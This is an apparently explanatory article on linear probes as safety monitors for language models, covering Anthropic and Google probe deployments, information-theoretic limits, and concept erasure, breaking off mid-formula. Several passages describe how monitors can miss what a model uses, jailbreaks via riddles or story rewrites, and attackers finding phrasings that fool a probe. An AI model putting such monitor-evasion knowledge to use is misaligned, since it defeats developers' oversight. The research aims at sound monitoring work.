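# Whether linearly separable concepts guarantee that monitors see the information models actually use

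## What linear probes, monitors and concept erasure do

A linear probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers inside a neural network to estimate whether some property is present, such as whether a user has asked for help with a cyberattack. Researchers call such a property a concept, meaning anything about the input or the model's behaviour that people can label. Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and Gemini, now use probes as monitors, which run alongside the model and raise an alarm when the probe's score passes a threshold. A concept can be easy to read from a model's internals without affecting what the model does next, so a monitor with access to those internals does not necessarily track what the model bases its answer on.

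### Hidden states and probes

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describes what a layer does in a transformer, the design behind most current language models. An attention module moves information between token positions, and then a small network called a multilayer perceptron transforms the numbers at each position separately. Both add their results to the existing list instead of replacing it. The list at layer 20 is therefore the original list plus everything the first 20 layers have added. A hidden state, written h, is the list at one layer and one position, and in a large model it contains thousands of numbers.

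To build a probe, a developer needs labelled examples. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, used WildGuardMix, a collection with 86,800 training prompts, each with the label harmful or harmless and many of them written to fool safety systems. They ran the prompts through a language model, took the hidden states at a chosen layer and averaged them over all the tokens, so that each prompt became a single list h. A linear probe then computes the score

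s = w·h + b

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. The probe computes w·h by multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the products. Another function converts s into a probability between 0 and 1. Fitting the probe adjusts w and b to bring the probabilities as close as possible to the labels, with the heaviest penalties for confident mistakes, and leaves the language model unchanged.

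If a hidden state has two numbers, and the probe has w = (2, −1) and b = −4, the state (3, 1) scores 6 − 1 − 4 = 1 and the state (1, 1) scores 2 − 1 − 4 = −3. A threshold of zero therefore flags only the first. The points that score zero form a straight line. When the hidden state has thousands of numbers, they form a flat boundary, the higher-dimensional counterpart of a line. A concept is linearly separable when one such boundary divides the cases that have it from those that do not. No straight line can divide the points inside a circle from the points around it, so they are not linearly separable. A classifier that measured distance from the centre would still sort them perfectly. A concept arranged this way would be decodable, meaning that some classifier can recover it from the hidden state, but a linear probe would miss it.

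### Measuring a monitor

In practice, the scores of harmful and harmless cases overlap, so raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but increases the number of harmful cases missed. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that set off the alarm, and recall is the share of harmful cases that set it off. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance across all thresholds as the probability that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1.0 for a perfect detector.

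A monitor can have a high AUROC and still be useless. Suppose that 1% of harmless requests score above every harmful one, while the other 99% score below them all. The AUROC is 0.99, but a developer who will tolerate only one false alarm per thousand harmless requests has to set the threshold above all the harmful requests, so the monitor catches none of them. Performance at low false-alarm rates matters most for a commercial chatbot because nearly all its traffic is harmless. With a million harmless requests a day, a false-alarm rate of 1% means 10,000 wrongly flagged requests.

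Developers therefore fix the false-alarm rate before comparing detectors. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic set their detectors to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot exchanges. With their best linear probe, about 1.4% of recorded jailbreaks, meaning prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, still succeeded. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google also prioritized avoiding false alarms. They chose thresholds using a formula that weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

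### Why developers use probes as monitors

The main attraction of probes is that they add little computation, because they reuse hidden states the model has already computed. The usual alternative is to have a second language model read every exchange, which can double the computing bill if that model is as capable as the first. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an openly available Google model, needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier of only 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

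Anthropic tested a monitor of this kind on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 between December 1, 2025 and January 1, 2026, in a shadow deployment, which runs alongside the working system. A linear probe scored every exchange and passed about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier. The final score combined the probe's and the classifier's scores, with slightly more weight on the probe's. The system flagged 0.05% of the traffic. Testers then made about 198,000 attempts to break it over an estimated 1,736 hours, and Cunningham and colleagues report a single serious vulnerability.

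Google's results with *linear* probes are more mixed. Kramár and colleagues tested probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, and their work informed the misuse monitors Google runs on user-facing versions of Gemini. Their best probes came close to the accuracy of prompted language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The plain linear probe, which averages over all tokens, did much worse. It missed 14% of attacks in short prompts and 99% of attacks in very long ones, presumably because averaging over a huge amount of harmless code dilutes the signal from one harmful passage. The probe the team selected for further work, which includes nonlinear steps, averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest result. It missed only 3% of attacks in the very long prompts, but 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. A monitor based on the language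 model Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21% of those rewritten attacks.

The other attraction of a probe is that it does not need legible text. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who got a model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", or to answer in riddles, so that the output looked innocent on its own. The model still has to work out what the riddle stands for, and a probe might detect that. They also found that the probe's scores agreed less with those of two separate classifiers than the classifiers' scores agreed with each other, which gives some support to the idea because it suggests that hidden states offer signals the text does not. Barez and colleagues go further and argue that monitoring internals could catch deceptive reasoning that never shows in behaviour. Yet they consider probes suitable for tasks such as early detection and triage, but not for judging whether a model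 is safe. They are cautious because the riddle argument depends on an unstated premise, that the probe picks up the same information the model relies on to answer.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks store concepts as directions in the space of hidden states, which lets a weighted sum detect them. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates several versions of this claim. The strong version is that all the concepts a network uses are linear, and the weak version is that some are. A causal version starts from pairs such as "king" and "queen". It holds that the differences within such pairs lie in a shared subspace, that a linear probe can measure the concept, and that adding a fixed list of numbers to the hidden state changes the concept.

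Plenty of evidence supports the weak version. Researchers have reported linear directions for many concepts, including sentiment, truthfulness, refusal, deception and harmful behaviour. The strong version has clear counterexamples. In the language models GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months of the year lie on circles. Several models arrange the numbers they use in two-digit addition along a spiral. In the gated recurrent unit, an older kind of network, a token's position in its sequence takes the form of nested shells. Researchers also found no linear form for some relations, such as the one between a company and its chief executive, although the relation between a country and its capital has one. The difference seems to depend on how often the paired names occur together in the training data.

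Linear probes can still work on some of these exceptions. If a model represents the days of the week as points on a circle, a straight cut can separate any one point from the rest, so a linear probe could still tell Monday from the other six days. But it could not separate the middle shell of an onion-like representation from the shells inside and outside it.

The choice of concept also matters. One group trained a model on records of Othello games and looked for the state of the board in its hidden states. Linear probes for "black" and "white" pieces reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, but accuracy rose to 99% when the researchers changed the labels to "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move. Lee and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis can be tested only for a specific model, layer, concept and dataset. They add that the main theoretical results in its favour cover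 only the last layer, while experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle of the network. Google's probes read a middle layer, where developers who rely on linearity have only experimental evidence for it.

### Information and use

Lee and colleagues also distinguish whether a concept becomes linearly readable in a hidden state from whether later layers use it to produce the output. This is the distinction that matters most for monitoring. Probes address whether the concept is readable. Stating the difference exactly requires two ideas, mutual information and intervention.

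Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A fair coin flip carries one bit of uncertainty. If a number in a hidden state always records how the coin fell, the number and the coin share one bit. They share about half a bit if the number records the wrong side 11% of the time, and none if the number is unrelated to the coin. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a probe of unlimited power would in effect measure mutual information. A linear probe detects only the information that a weighted sum can extract.

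A model can use a concept only if its hidden states share information with that concept. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on concept erasure, explains that a model's output cannot contain more information about a concept than the hidden states it comes from. But shared information doesn't guarantee that the model uses the concept. Since layers add to what is already there, a hidden state can carry leftovers from earlier processing that nothing later in the model uses.

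Observation alone cannot show whether a model uses the information a probe finds. A car's fuel gauge predicts how far the car will go, but pushing the needle up by hand adds no distance. In an intervention, which is like pushing the needle, the researcher edits a hidden state partway through a run, leaves the prompt and the rest of the model alone, and checks whether the output changes. If it does, the model uses the information that the edit changed. One common intervention takes the part of the hidden state that a probe reads in a run on one prompt and copies it into a run on another. Sharkey and colleagues advise treating a successful probe only as a source of hypotheses about what the network uses, which interventions or other methods then have to confirm.

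Concept erasure edits hidden states so that a given class of probes can no longer read a concept. Fairness researchers use it to try to keep a hiring classifier, for example, from taking gender or race into account, and interpretability researchers use it to see whether removing a concept changes the model's behaviour. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) tested erasure on word vectors. Before erasure, a linear classifier told words with male associations from words with female ones with 100% accuracy. Afterwards its accuracy was 49.3%, about chance, but a small nonlinear network trained on the same edited vectors still reached 85.0%. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026), which proposes a remedy, reports that earlier erasure methods are still vulnerable to nonlinear classifiers.

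A linear probe's failure therefore does not show that the concept is gone. Monitoring depends on probes succeeding, and a developer might try to ensure this by training the model to keep harmful concepts where a linear probe can find them. Sharkey and colleagues think that building concepts in during training makes it more likely that the parts of the network assigned to them matter causally, but this is not guaranteed. Even if a model has learned to make "this request is harmful" linearly readable, and the monitor reads it correctly every time, the reading may still not show how the model decides what to do.

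## What the guarantee would require, and a small network that breaks it

A developer who trains a model to keep harmfulness linearly readable hopes that a monitor will then see what the model acts on. That follows only if five things are true:

1. The concept is separable on new data, and not just on the training examples.
2. The probe reads the concept itself and not something that tends to accompany it.
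3. The model uses what the probe reads.
4. No other route through the network carries information that affects the decision.
5. All this remains true when the inputs change or the developer trains the model further.

Training adjusts a model to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model is. To make a concept readable, the developer adds a second loss that grows when a probe on the hidden state mislabels an example. This second loss depends on the layers that produce the hidden state but not on later layers, so it doesn't train the later layers to use the concept.

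Philosophers also distinguish carrying information from using it. Harding's *Operationalizing representation in natural language processing* (2023), discussed in *Representation in large language models* (2025), counts a pattern of activity as a representation only if the system uses the pattern's information to perform the task.

A model can meet one condition and fail the next. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, 2026) tested π0.5, a model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. On ordinary runs, a linear probe on the first layer explained 95% of the variation in their chosen concept, the share of the task still to do. But when they changed the object named in the instruction, for example from a pear to an apple, the probe's estimate hardly changed, probably because it relied on the images alone. A probe on a later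 layer responded to such changes after they trained it on altered instructions, but it explained only 33% of the variation on ordinary runs.

Bhardwaj and colleagues then edited the first layer so that its probe would read an extra fifth of the task as finished. The readings at later layers stayed the same, and the robot's actions remained far from those of the later stage. This doesn't rule out that the model uses progress information stored elsewhere. The probe still detected stalled runs well, so a signal can be useful for monitoring even when editing it has no effect.

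### Why separable training data is weak evidence

If three points in a plane do not lie on one line, a straight line can separate those labeled harmful from those labeled harmless, whatever the labels are. Likewise, a flat boundary can separate d + 1 points in d dimensions under any labeling if the points are in general position, meaning here that no single flat boundary passes through all of them.

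A linear probe has d weights and one constant, so the developer can choose d + 1 numbers. Suppose the developer labels harmful examples +1 and harmless ones −1, and requires the probe's score to equal the label on each of d + 1 examples. This gives d + 1 linear equations in d + 1 unknowns, which always have a solution when the points are in general position. A hidden state in Llama-2-7B, an openly available model from Meta, contains 4,096 numbers, so a probe can perfectly separate 4,097 of these states even if the labels are random.

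With more points, some labellings stop being separable. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the count by adding one point at a time. A separable labelling of the old points produces two new ones if some dividing boundary could pass through the new point, and one if not. For a probe with a threshold, the number of separable labellings of p points comes to

2 × [(p−1 choose 0) + (p−1 choose 1) + … + (p−1 choose d)]

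For the four corners of a square, this gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 separable labellings out of 16. The other two put opposite corners in the same class. In 4,096 dimensions, half of all labellings of 8,194 points are separable. The share falls sharply around that number, from above 98% at 8,000 points to effectively zero at 9,000.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) used a sample of this size in *Pretty Linear Liars*, where they fitted linear probes on 8,000 prompts to predict people's birth years from Llama-2-7B's hidden states. When they held back a fifth of the prompts, the plain probe's mean squared error was 0.05 on the prompts used for fitting and 0.38 on the rest. Always guessing the average year would give an error of about 1, so the probe had learned to predict birth years, but much less accurately than its training error suggested.

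A larger dataset removes this worry, because almost no random labelling of a collection the size of WildGuardMix would be separable in 4,096 dimensions. However, the count assumes fixed hidden states. A developer who trains the model as well as the probe can move individual states across the boundary, which makes it possible to memorize many more labels.

One check for memorization is to fit the probe to random labels. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes control tasks that give each word a random label, because a probe can score well just by memorizing words. Bhardwaj and colleagues shuffled their progress labels and found that even large nonlinear probes did much worse on the shuffled labels than on the true ones. Another check is to test the probe on held-out examples. Together, these checks can show that a concept is separable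 on new data of the same kind, but neither shows whether the model uses it.

### A network that ignores its readable concept

Suppose a model's hidden state has three numbers. Let c be +1 if a request is harmful and −1 if it is harmless. Let u be a fair coin flip, also +1 or −1, which stands for some irrelevant detail of the prompt. The three numbers are

h1 = c, h2 = u, h3 = u·c

The added loss put the concept in h1. The model learned h2 and h3 from its original task. It outputs the sign of h2·h3, where +1 means it writes attack code and −1 means it writes ordinary code. Since u·u is always 1, h2·h3 = u·u·c = c, so the model writes attack code exactly when the request is harmful.

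An ordinary neural network can compute this product. A ReLU unit, a standard component, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Two such units give an absolute value, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so four units are enough for

h2·h3 = (|h2 + h3| − |h2 − h3|) / 2

If h2 and h3 are equal, the absolute values are 2 and 0, and the result is 1. If they differ, the absolute values are 0 and 2, and the result is −1.

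The monitor is a linear probe with w = (1, 0, 0) and b = 0, so it flags an input when h1 is positive. Fitting a probe to all three numbers would give the same monitor, because h2 and h3 are each uncorrelated with c.

| c | u | h1 | h2 | h3 | Alarm | Output | Output after flipping h1 | Output after flipping h3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | on | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | on | +1 | +1 | −1 |
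| −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | off | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | off | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The probe is always right about the concept, and the alarm always matches the output. But flipping h1 changes only the alarm, and flipping h3 changes only the output. The information that determines the output is in the combination of h2 and h3. Their product follows the exclusive-or pattern, in which the answer depends on whether two inputs agree. *Functional Information Decomposition* (2025) calculates that each input to an exclusive-or provides 0 bits about the answer on its own and that the pair provides 1 bit. In the plane of h2 and h3, the harmful cases are at opposite corners of a square, so no linear probe on those two numbers could separate them from the harmless ones.

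Ordinary test data cannot reveal the problem. Three numbers that are each +1 or −1 allow eight hidden states, but only the four in the table occur, because every prompt gives h1 = h2·h3. A different model that output the sign of h1 would behave identically on all four. A developer could not distinguish the two models by collecting more prompts of the same kind, and accuracy and AUROC would be perfect for both. The models differ only in the other four states, which a researcher has to create by intervention.

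Something similar happens in trained networks. Emneby and colleagues studied a small transformer that predicts sequences made up of three symbols, which requires tracking the probabilities of three unobserved states. They used every sequence of up to eight symbols, so there was no further test data to collect. A linear probe recovered the probabilities almost perfectly, but editing the hidden state along the directions it read had almost no effect on the model's predictions. Another probe, with a penalty on large weights, was less accurate, but edits along its directions changed the predictions mostly as expected. This shows that the model did use the probabilities, even though the more accurate probe had not found the directions it used.

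The split between what a probe reads and what the model uses is less complete in a larger model. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) broke the hidden states of Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into thousands of components and removed some that a truthfulness probe weighted heavily. When the model's output was also highly sensitive to the removed components, its true-or-false answer changed in 13 to 27% of cases. When only the probe weighted them heavily, the answer changed in 6% of cases, compared with 1% when random components were removed.

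Interventions may also fail to single out one explanation of how a network works. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute exclusive-or. They found 85 parts of it that could each reproduce the full network's behaviour, and two different algorithms that both passed their intervention tests perfectly. Monitoring doesn't require a unique explanation, though. In the three-number network, flipping h1 once is enough to show that the monitor is reading a number the model ignores.

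The three-number network refutes the guarantee, but it is contrived and doesn't show how often real models fail in this way. A model that learns its task and the added loss together may well come to rely on h1, because once h1 contains the concept, using it takes a single weight. The risk that the model doesn't use h1 is greater when the developer adds the loss later. If the model already gets the right answers from h2 and h3, its original loss doesn't train it to switch to h1.

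#### When the readable number goes wrong

Now suppose new phrasings make h1 equal −1 for 5% of harmful requests but leave h2 and h3 unchanged. Out of 10,000 harmful requests, the monitor misses 500, while the model writes attack code for all 10,000. The monitor's AUROC is still 0.975, counting ties as half. An attacker can look for more phrasings that fool the monitor without any risk of spoiling the attack.

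If the model had used h1, it would have written ordinary code in those 500 cases, so the monitor's mistakes would have coincided with the model's own and done no harm. The advantage of using h1 depends on what the output means. If +1 stood for refusing the request, a model that used h1 would fail to refuse in the 500 cases the monitor missed. A model that used h2 and h3 instead would then be safer, because it would still refuse in those cases.

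Further training could make the errors more common. If the developer drops the added loss, nothing in the original loss keeps h1 equal to c, because the output does not depend on h1.

### When the concept is only part of the decision

A model may also use the concept but combine it with other information. Let C be 1 if a request is harmful and 0 if not, and let E be 1 if the prompt contains a particular phrase and 0 if not. C and E are independent, and each is 1 half the time. The model writes attack code (D = 1) only when C and E are both 1, so D = C AND E. The monitor reads C perfectly, and changing C inside the model changes the output whenever the phrase is present. This model passes the intervention test that the three-number network failed.

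Even so, the monitor has less than half of the information in the decision. D is 1 a quarter of the time, so the uncertainty about it is

¼ × log₂ 4 + ¾ × log₂ (4/3) = 0.811 bits

When C is 0, D is 0, but when C is 1, D depends entirely on E, which leaves one bit of uncertainty. On average, 0.5 bits of uncertainty remain after the monitor reads C, so the mutual information is 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits, or about 38% of the total. *Quantifying synergistic information remains an unsolved problem* (2011) gives the same figure for each input to an AND and attributes the remaining 0.189 bits to the two inputs in combination.

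The alarm sounds for every output that contains attack code, but half of the alarms are for requests where the model writes none. Treated as a prediction of D, the alarm is right 75% of the time, which is no better than always predicting that the model will behave. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for monitors that read the reasoning a model writes before its answer. For the reasoning to make a monitor more accurate than one that sees only the prompt, the reasoning must share information with the output, but sharing information does not guarantee an improvement.

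The number of bits also does not determine which mistakes the monitor makes. Suppose the phrase is a backdoor that triggers attack code by itself, so that D = C OR E. The monitor again has 0.311 of the 0.811 bits. This time every alarm is correct, but the monitor misses the third of attack-code outputs that the phrase alone triggers.

Anwar and colleagues also put a limit on what a monitor can lose by not reading one channel. They compare a monitor that sees only the written reasoning with one that sees the hidden states as well. The same inequality applies to a probe's score S and the rest of the hidden state R:

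best accuracy with S and R − best accuracy with S alone ≤ √(2 × I(D; R | S))

I(D; R | S) is the information, in nats, that R adds about the decision once S is known. One bit is 0.693 nats. In the AND example, E adds 0.5 bits. The formula gives a loose limit here, allowing a loss of up to 83 percentage points when the actual loss is 25. To use it to guarantee a loss of no more than one point, a developer would have to show that the unread part of the hidden state adds less than about 0.00007 bits.

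### A condition that would be enough

The monitor would capture all the information that drives a decision if the decision depended on the hidden states only through the score the monitor reads. Then, if the score were held fixed, no other change to the hidden states, at any layer or position, would alter the decision.

The proof uses the data processing inequality, the same principle that *LEACE* relies on when it states that a model cannot use a concept its hidden states lack. Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, states it for a chain X → Y → Z, in which Z depends on X only through Y. Z then has no more information about X than Y has:

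I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

To see why, split the information that Y and Z jointly have about X in two ways:

I(X; Y, Z) = I(X; Y) + I(X; Z | Y)

I(X; Y, Z) = I(X; Z) + I(X; Y | Z)

The last term in the first line is zero because Z adds no information about X once Y is known. The last term in the second line cannot be negative. I(X; Y) therefore equals I(X; Z) plus this nonnegative term, which proves the inequality.

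Let H be the hidden states, S the score and D the decision. The probe computes S from H, so S cannot contain more information about the decision than H does, and I(S; D) ≤ I(H; D). Under the condition, H affects D only through S, so H → S → D is a chain and I(H; D) ≤ I(S; D). The two quantities are therefore equal, and the score contains all the information about the decision that the hidden states do. Tulsiani calls a quantity with this property a sufficient statistic.

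A developer cannot infer the condition from the equality. In the three-number network, h1 predicts the output perfectly on every prompt, so it is a sufficient statistic too. But the condition fails because flipping h3 while holding h1 fixed reverses the output, and the condition must hold even for hidden states that no ordinary prompt produces.

The condition is very hard for a transformer to meet. Each layer adds to the hidden state rather than replacing it, so information that a probe does not measure at layer 20 can pass straight to layer 21. One score captures only one direction out of thousands, and attention can bring in information from positions the monitor does not read. A single number could not determine a whole reply, so the condition makes sense only for a narrow decision, such as whether to refuse. Concept bottleneck models, which base their predictions on a layer of scores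 for labelled concepts, are an attempt to build this condition into the network.

The proof doesn't require the score to measure harmfulness. A score could meet the condition while tracking some other property, and the monitor would then detect the information the model uses but mislabel it as harmfulness.

The monitor can also lose information by recording only whether the alarm sounded, and not the score. Suppose the score takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 equally often and the model writes attack code only at 3, so the score determines the decision. If the alarm sounds at 2 or above, a record of the alarm alone contains 0.311 of the 0.811 bits about the decision, as in the AND example, and half of the alarms are false. If the model instead acts at 2 or above and the alarm sounds only at 3, the monitor misses half of the attacks. Setting the alarm at the score where the model's behaviour changes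 would solve both problems, but a threshold chosen to limit false alarms may fall at a different score.

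## Information that linear erasure leaves behind

The three-number network could work without the linearly readable copy of its concept because it held a second copy that no linear probe on the other two numbers could find. Concept erasure experiments test what other classifiers can recover once linear probes fail, which gives some evidence about whether trained networks also hold such copies.

### Removing one direction at a time

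Ravfogel and colleagues erased gender from word vectors with a method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept. Its weights w define a direction.
2. Subtract from every vector its component along that direction, so that x becomes x − (w·x / w·w) w. The classifier now gives every vector the same score.
3. Train a new classifier on the edited vectors and repeat, until no new classifier beats always guessing the commonest label.

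For a concept with two values, each round removes one dimension. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on the word vectors. After ten rounds, a linear classifier distinguished male-associated from female-associated words with 54.4% accuracy. When they removed ten hand-picked directions, such as the difference between "he" and "she", accuracy was 80.7%. For biographies processed by BERT, an older language model whose hidden states contain 768 numbers, they used 300 classifiers. They concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions.

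The number of rounds overstates how many directions must be removed. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, x1 = c + n and x2 = n, where c is the concept (+1 or −1) and n is unrelated noise. Since x1 − x2 = c, the first classifier learns w = (1, −1). Removing that direction replaces both numbers with their average, c/2 + n, which still depends on c. If n is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a second classifier gets 69% of cases right. INLP then removes the direction (1, 1), which erases the noise along with the rest of the concept.

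A better choice is the direction between the class averages, which are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Removing (1, 0) leaves (0, n), which contains no information about c, so removing one direction is enough. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) applies this idea to gender in word vectors. A single projection prevented linear classifiers from predicting gender about as well as INLP's 35 rounds did, and it changed the words' nearest neighbours less.

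The extra rounds still matter for monitoring because a probe reads only one direction. If a new classifier succeeds after that direction is removed, the rest of the hidden state holds linear information that the probe does not read. In the example, x1 + x2 is a second, noisy measure of c, and a model could rely on it while the monitor reads x1 − x2.

### The LEACE theorem

*LEACE* explains why so few directions are enough. It proves that every class has the same average hidden state if and only if no linear predictor achieves a lower average loss than the best constant predictor under any convex loss. A linear predictor computes a score w·x + b for each class from the hidden state x, while a constant predictor ignores x. A loss is convex if the average loss over several scores is never less than the loss at their average, as is true of the log loss used to fit most probes.

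One half of the proof follows from that definition. Within a class, the average loss is at least the loss at the class's average score, which is the score of the average hidden state. If all classes share the same average hidden state, they also share the same average score, so a constant predictor that outputs this score does at least as well.

For the other half, take two classes and let p be the share of harmful cases. The best constant predictor gives every case probability p. With Y = 1 for harmful cases and 0 for harmless ones, the slope of the average log loss with respect to w, measured at w = 0, is

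E[(p − Y)x] = p × (E[x] − E[x | Y = 1])

If the average of the harmful cases differs from the average of all cases, the slope is not zero, and a small change to w lowers the loss.

An eraser therefore only has to make the class averages equal. With k classes, the differences between the averages span at most k − 1 dimensions. LEACE removed 17 dimensions to erase 18 parts of speech from BERT. INLP removed 360 dimensions in 20 rounds, and a linear classifier still did better than guessing the most common label.

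The LEACE edit is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average hidden state, and subtracting it centres the data. W whitens the centred data, rescaling it so that every direction has the same variance and no two directions are correlated. P keeps only the directions in which the whitened data correlate with the concept. W⁺ undoes the whitening, and the formula subtracts the result from x. Of all linear edits that make the class averages equal, this one changes the hidden states least, in average squared distance.

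In the two-number example, LEACE subtracts c from the first number, turning (c + n, n) into (n, n). The average squared change is 1. Removing the direction between the class averages instead gives (0, n), with an average squared change of 2.

The theorem covers a linear probe's loss but not its accuracy. Place harmful cases at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and harmless ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), in the exclusive-or pattern. Both class averages are (0, 0), so logistic regression, the standard way to fit a linear probe with log loss, gives w = 0 and assigns every case a probability of one half. But the line x1 + x2 = 1 separates (1, 1) from the other three points, so it classifies three of the four correctly. Logistic regression does not produce this line because the point it misclassifies, (−1, −1), lies three times as far from it as the others. With the score x1 + x2 − 1, the average log loss is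 1.00 nats, compared with 0.69 for the constant predictor.

LEACE would not move these four points. It would also leave h2 and h3 in the three-number network unchanged, although their product determines the output.

### Information that a given kind of predictor can use

Mutual information includes everything that any predictor could extract. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, use a narrower measure called V-information, where V is a chosen class of predictors:

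I_V(X → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | X)

For a set of predictors V, H_V(Z) is the lowest average log loss that a predictor in V can reach on the concept Z without seeing the hidden state X, and H_V(Z | X) is the lowest it can reach with X. The difference, called the V-information, is the information about Z that predictors in V can use. For the exclusive-or points, it is 0 bits if V contains only linear predictors and 1 bit if V contains all predictors. An edit guards the concept against V if the remaining V-information is below some small number ε. In log-linear guardedness, V consists of logistic regression and its multi-class version.

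V-information can grow as a network processes its input. A computation on a hidden state cannot increase the state's mutual information with the concept, but it can put that information into a form that V can use. For example, a layer that multiplies the two exclusive-or numbers raises the linear information from 0 bits to 1.

Later steps may still be able to recover a concept after it has been erased from a hidden state. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell ask whether a person's gender can be inferred from the answers of a linear classifier that uses the erased states for another task, such as predicting the person's profession.

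#### Classifiers with two answers

A classifier that chooses between two professions cannot leak gender after linear erasure, given a restriction on how gender is predicted. Each predictor can output only two probabilities, such as 0.75 and 0.25, depending on which side of a flat boundary its input falls. The classifier's answer also depends only on the side of a flat boundary, so any such predictor of gender from the answer is equivalent to one that uses the hidden state directly. If no predictor of this kind can predict gender from the hidden state, none can predict it from the answer.

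When the two groups are equally large, the loss of a predictor restricted to two probabilities depends only on its accuracy, so guarding against it means that no line can separate the groups much better than chance. The exclusive-or points do not meet this condition, since one line classifies three of the four correctly, but they do satisfy the LEACE theorem. A two-answer classifier using the line x1 + x2 = 1 would reveal 0.311 bits about the concept. LEACE therefore does not provide the protection that the proof assumes.

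#### Classifiers with four answers

A classifier with four classes can leak the concept completely, even from log-linearly guarded data. A softmax classifier computes a linear score for each class, exponentiates the scores, and divides by their total to get probabilities. Suppose the four classes have weights α(1, 1), α(−1, 1), α(−1, −1) and α(1, −1), and the classifier is applied to the exclusive-or points. With α = 5, the point (1, 1) gets scores of 10, 0, −10 and 0, so the first class has a probability of about 99.99%. Each of the other points is also assigned to the class for its quadrant. The first and third classes contain the harmful cases and the other two the harmless ones, so a second linear classifier can read the concept perfectly from the first one's output.

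The four scores are linear functions of the point, so they contain no more linear information about the concept than the point itself. Picking the largest score is the nonlinear step. Language models end the same way, with one class per token in the vocabulary. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell identify the flaw in earlier papers' suggestion that this final layer could not recover a linearly erased concept because it is linear.

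Experiments tested the theory on BERT's hidden states for short biographies labelled by profession and gender. RLACE first erased gender by training a projection against a linear predictor of it. On the erased states, linear models predicted gender at most 2 percentage points more accurately than always guessing the more common gender. Ordinary classifiers trained to distinguish 15 pairs of professions then revealed little about gender. Binary classifiers trained specifically to expose gender revealed more, because the erasure did not generalize perfectly to new biographies.

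The researchers also trained classifiers with up to 64 possible answers to expose gender. Four to eight answers were enough to recover almost all of it. Such a classifier is in effect a small network with four to eight hidden units, so even a modest nonlinear step can use the information that linear erasure leaves behind. Because the researchers trained these classifiers specifically to reveal gender, the experiment does not show that an ordinary profession classifier would leak as much.

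An experiment in *LEACE* suggests that ordinary training can pick up some of the information that linear erasure leaves behind. It measures the difference between men and women in how often a classifier recognizes their true profession. Linear erasure cut the typical gap from 0.198 to 0.084. When the researchers retrained the classifier on the erased states, the gap rose to 0.158, while accuracy rose by less than one percentage point. The retrained classifier probably found gender-related information that linear probes for gender could not read, although the gap does not measure that information directly.

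### Nonlinear recovery and nonlinear erasure

Failing to find a concept with one nonlinear probe does not show that the concept is gone, because another nonlinear probe can still recover it. After Ravfogel and colleagues applied INLP to the word vectors, a small neural network still recovered gender with 85% accuracy. A support vector machine with a radial basis function kernel, a nonlinear probe that classifies points by their distance from training examples, did no better than chance.

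An early approach to nonlinear erasure applies linear erasure to a fixed set of nonlinear functions of the hidden state, such as products of pairs of its entries. As *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* explains, this stops only classifiers that are linear in those functions. Suppose the hidden state contains three independent coin flips, each +1 or −1, and the concept is their product. Neither the individual flips nor the products of pairs are correlated with the concept, so linear erasure on these would change nothing.

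LEOPARD, introduced by Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, tries to match the whole distribution of each class instead of just its average. It learns a projection onto r dimensions that minimizes a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy. To compute it, the method gives each pair of hidden states a similarity, which is 1 if they coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For classes A and B, the squared discrepancy is

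average similarity within A + average similarity within B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

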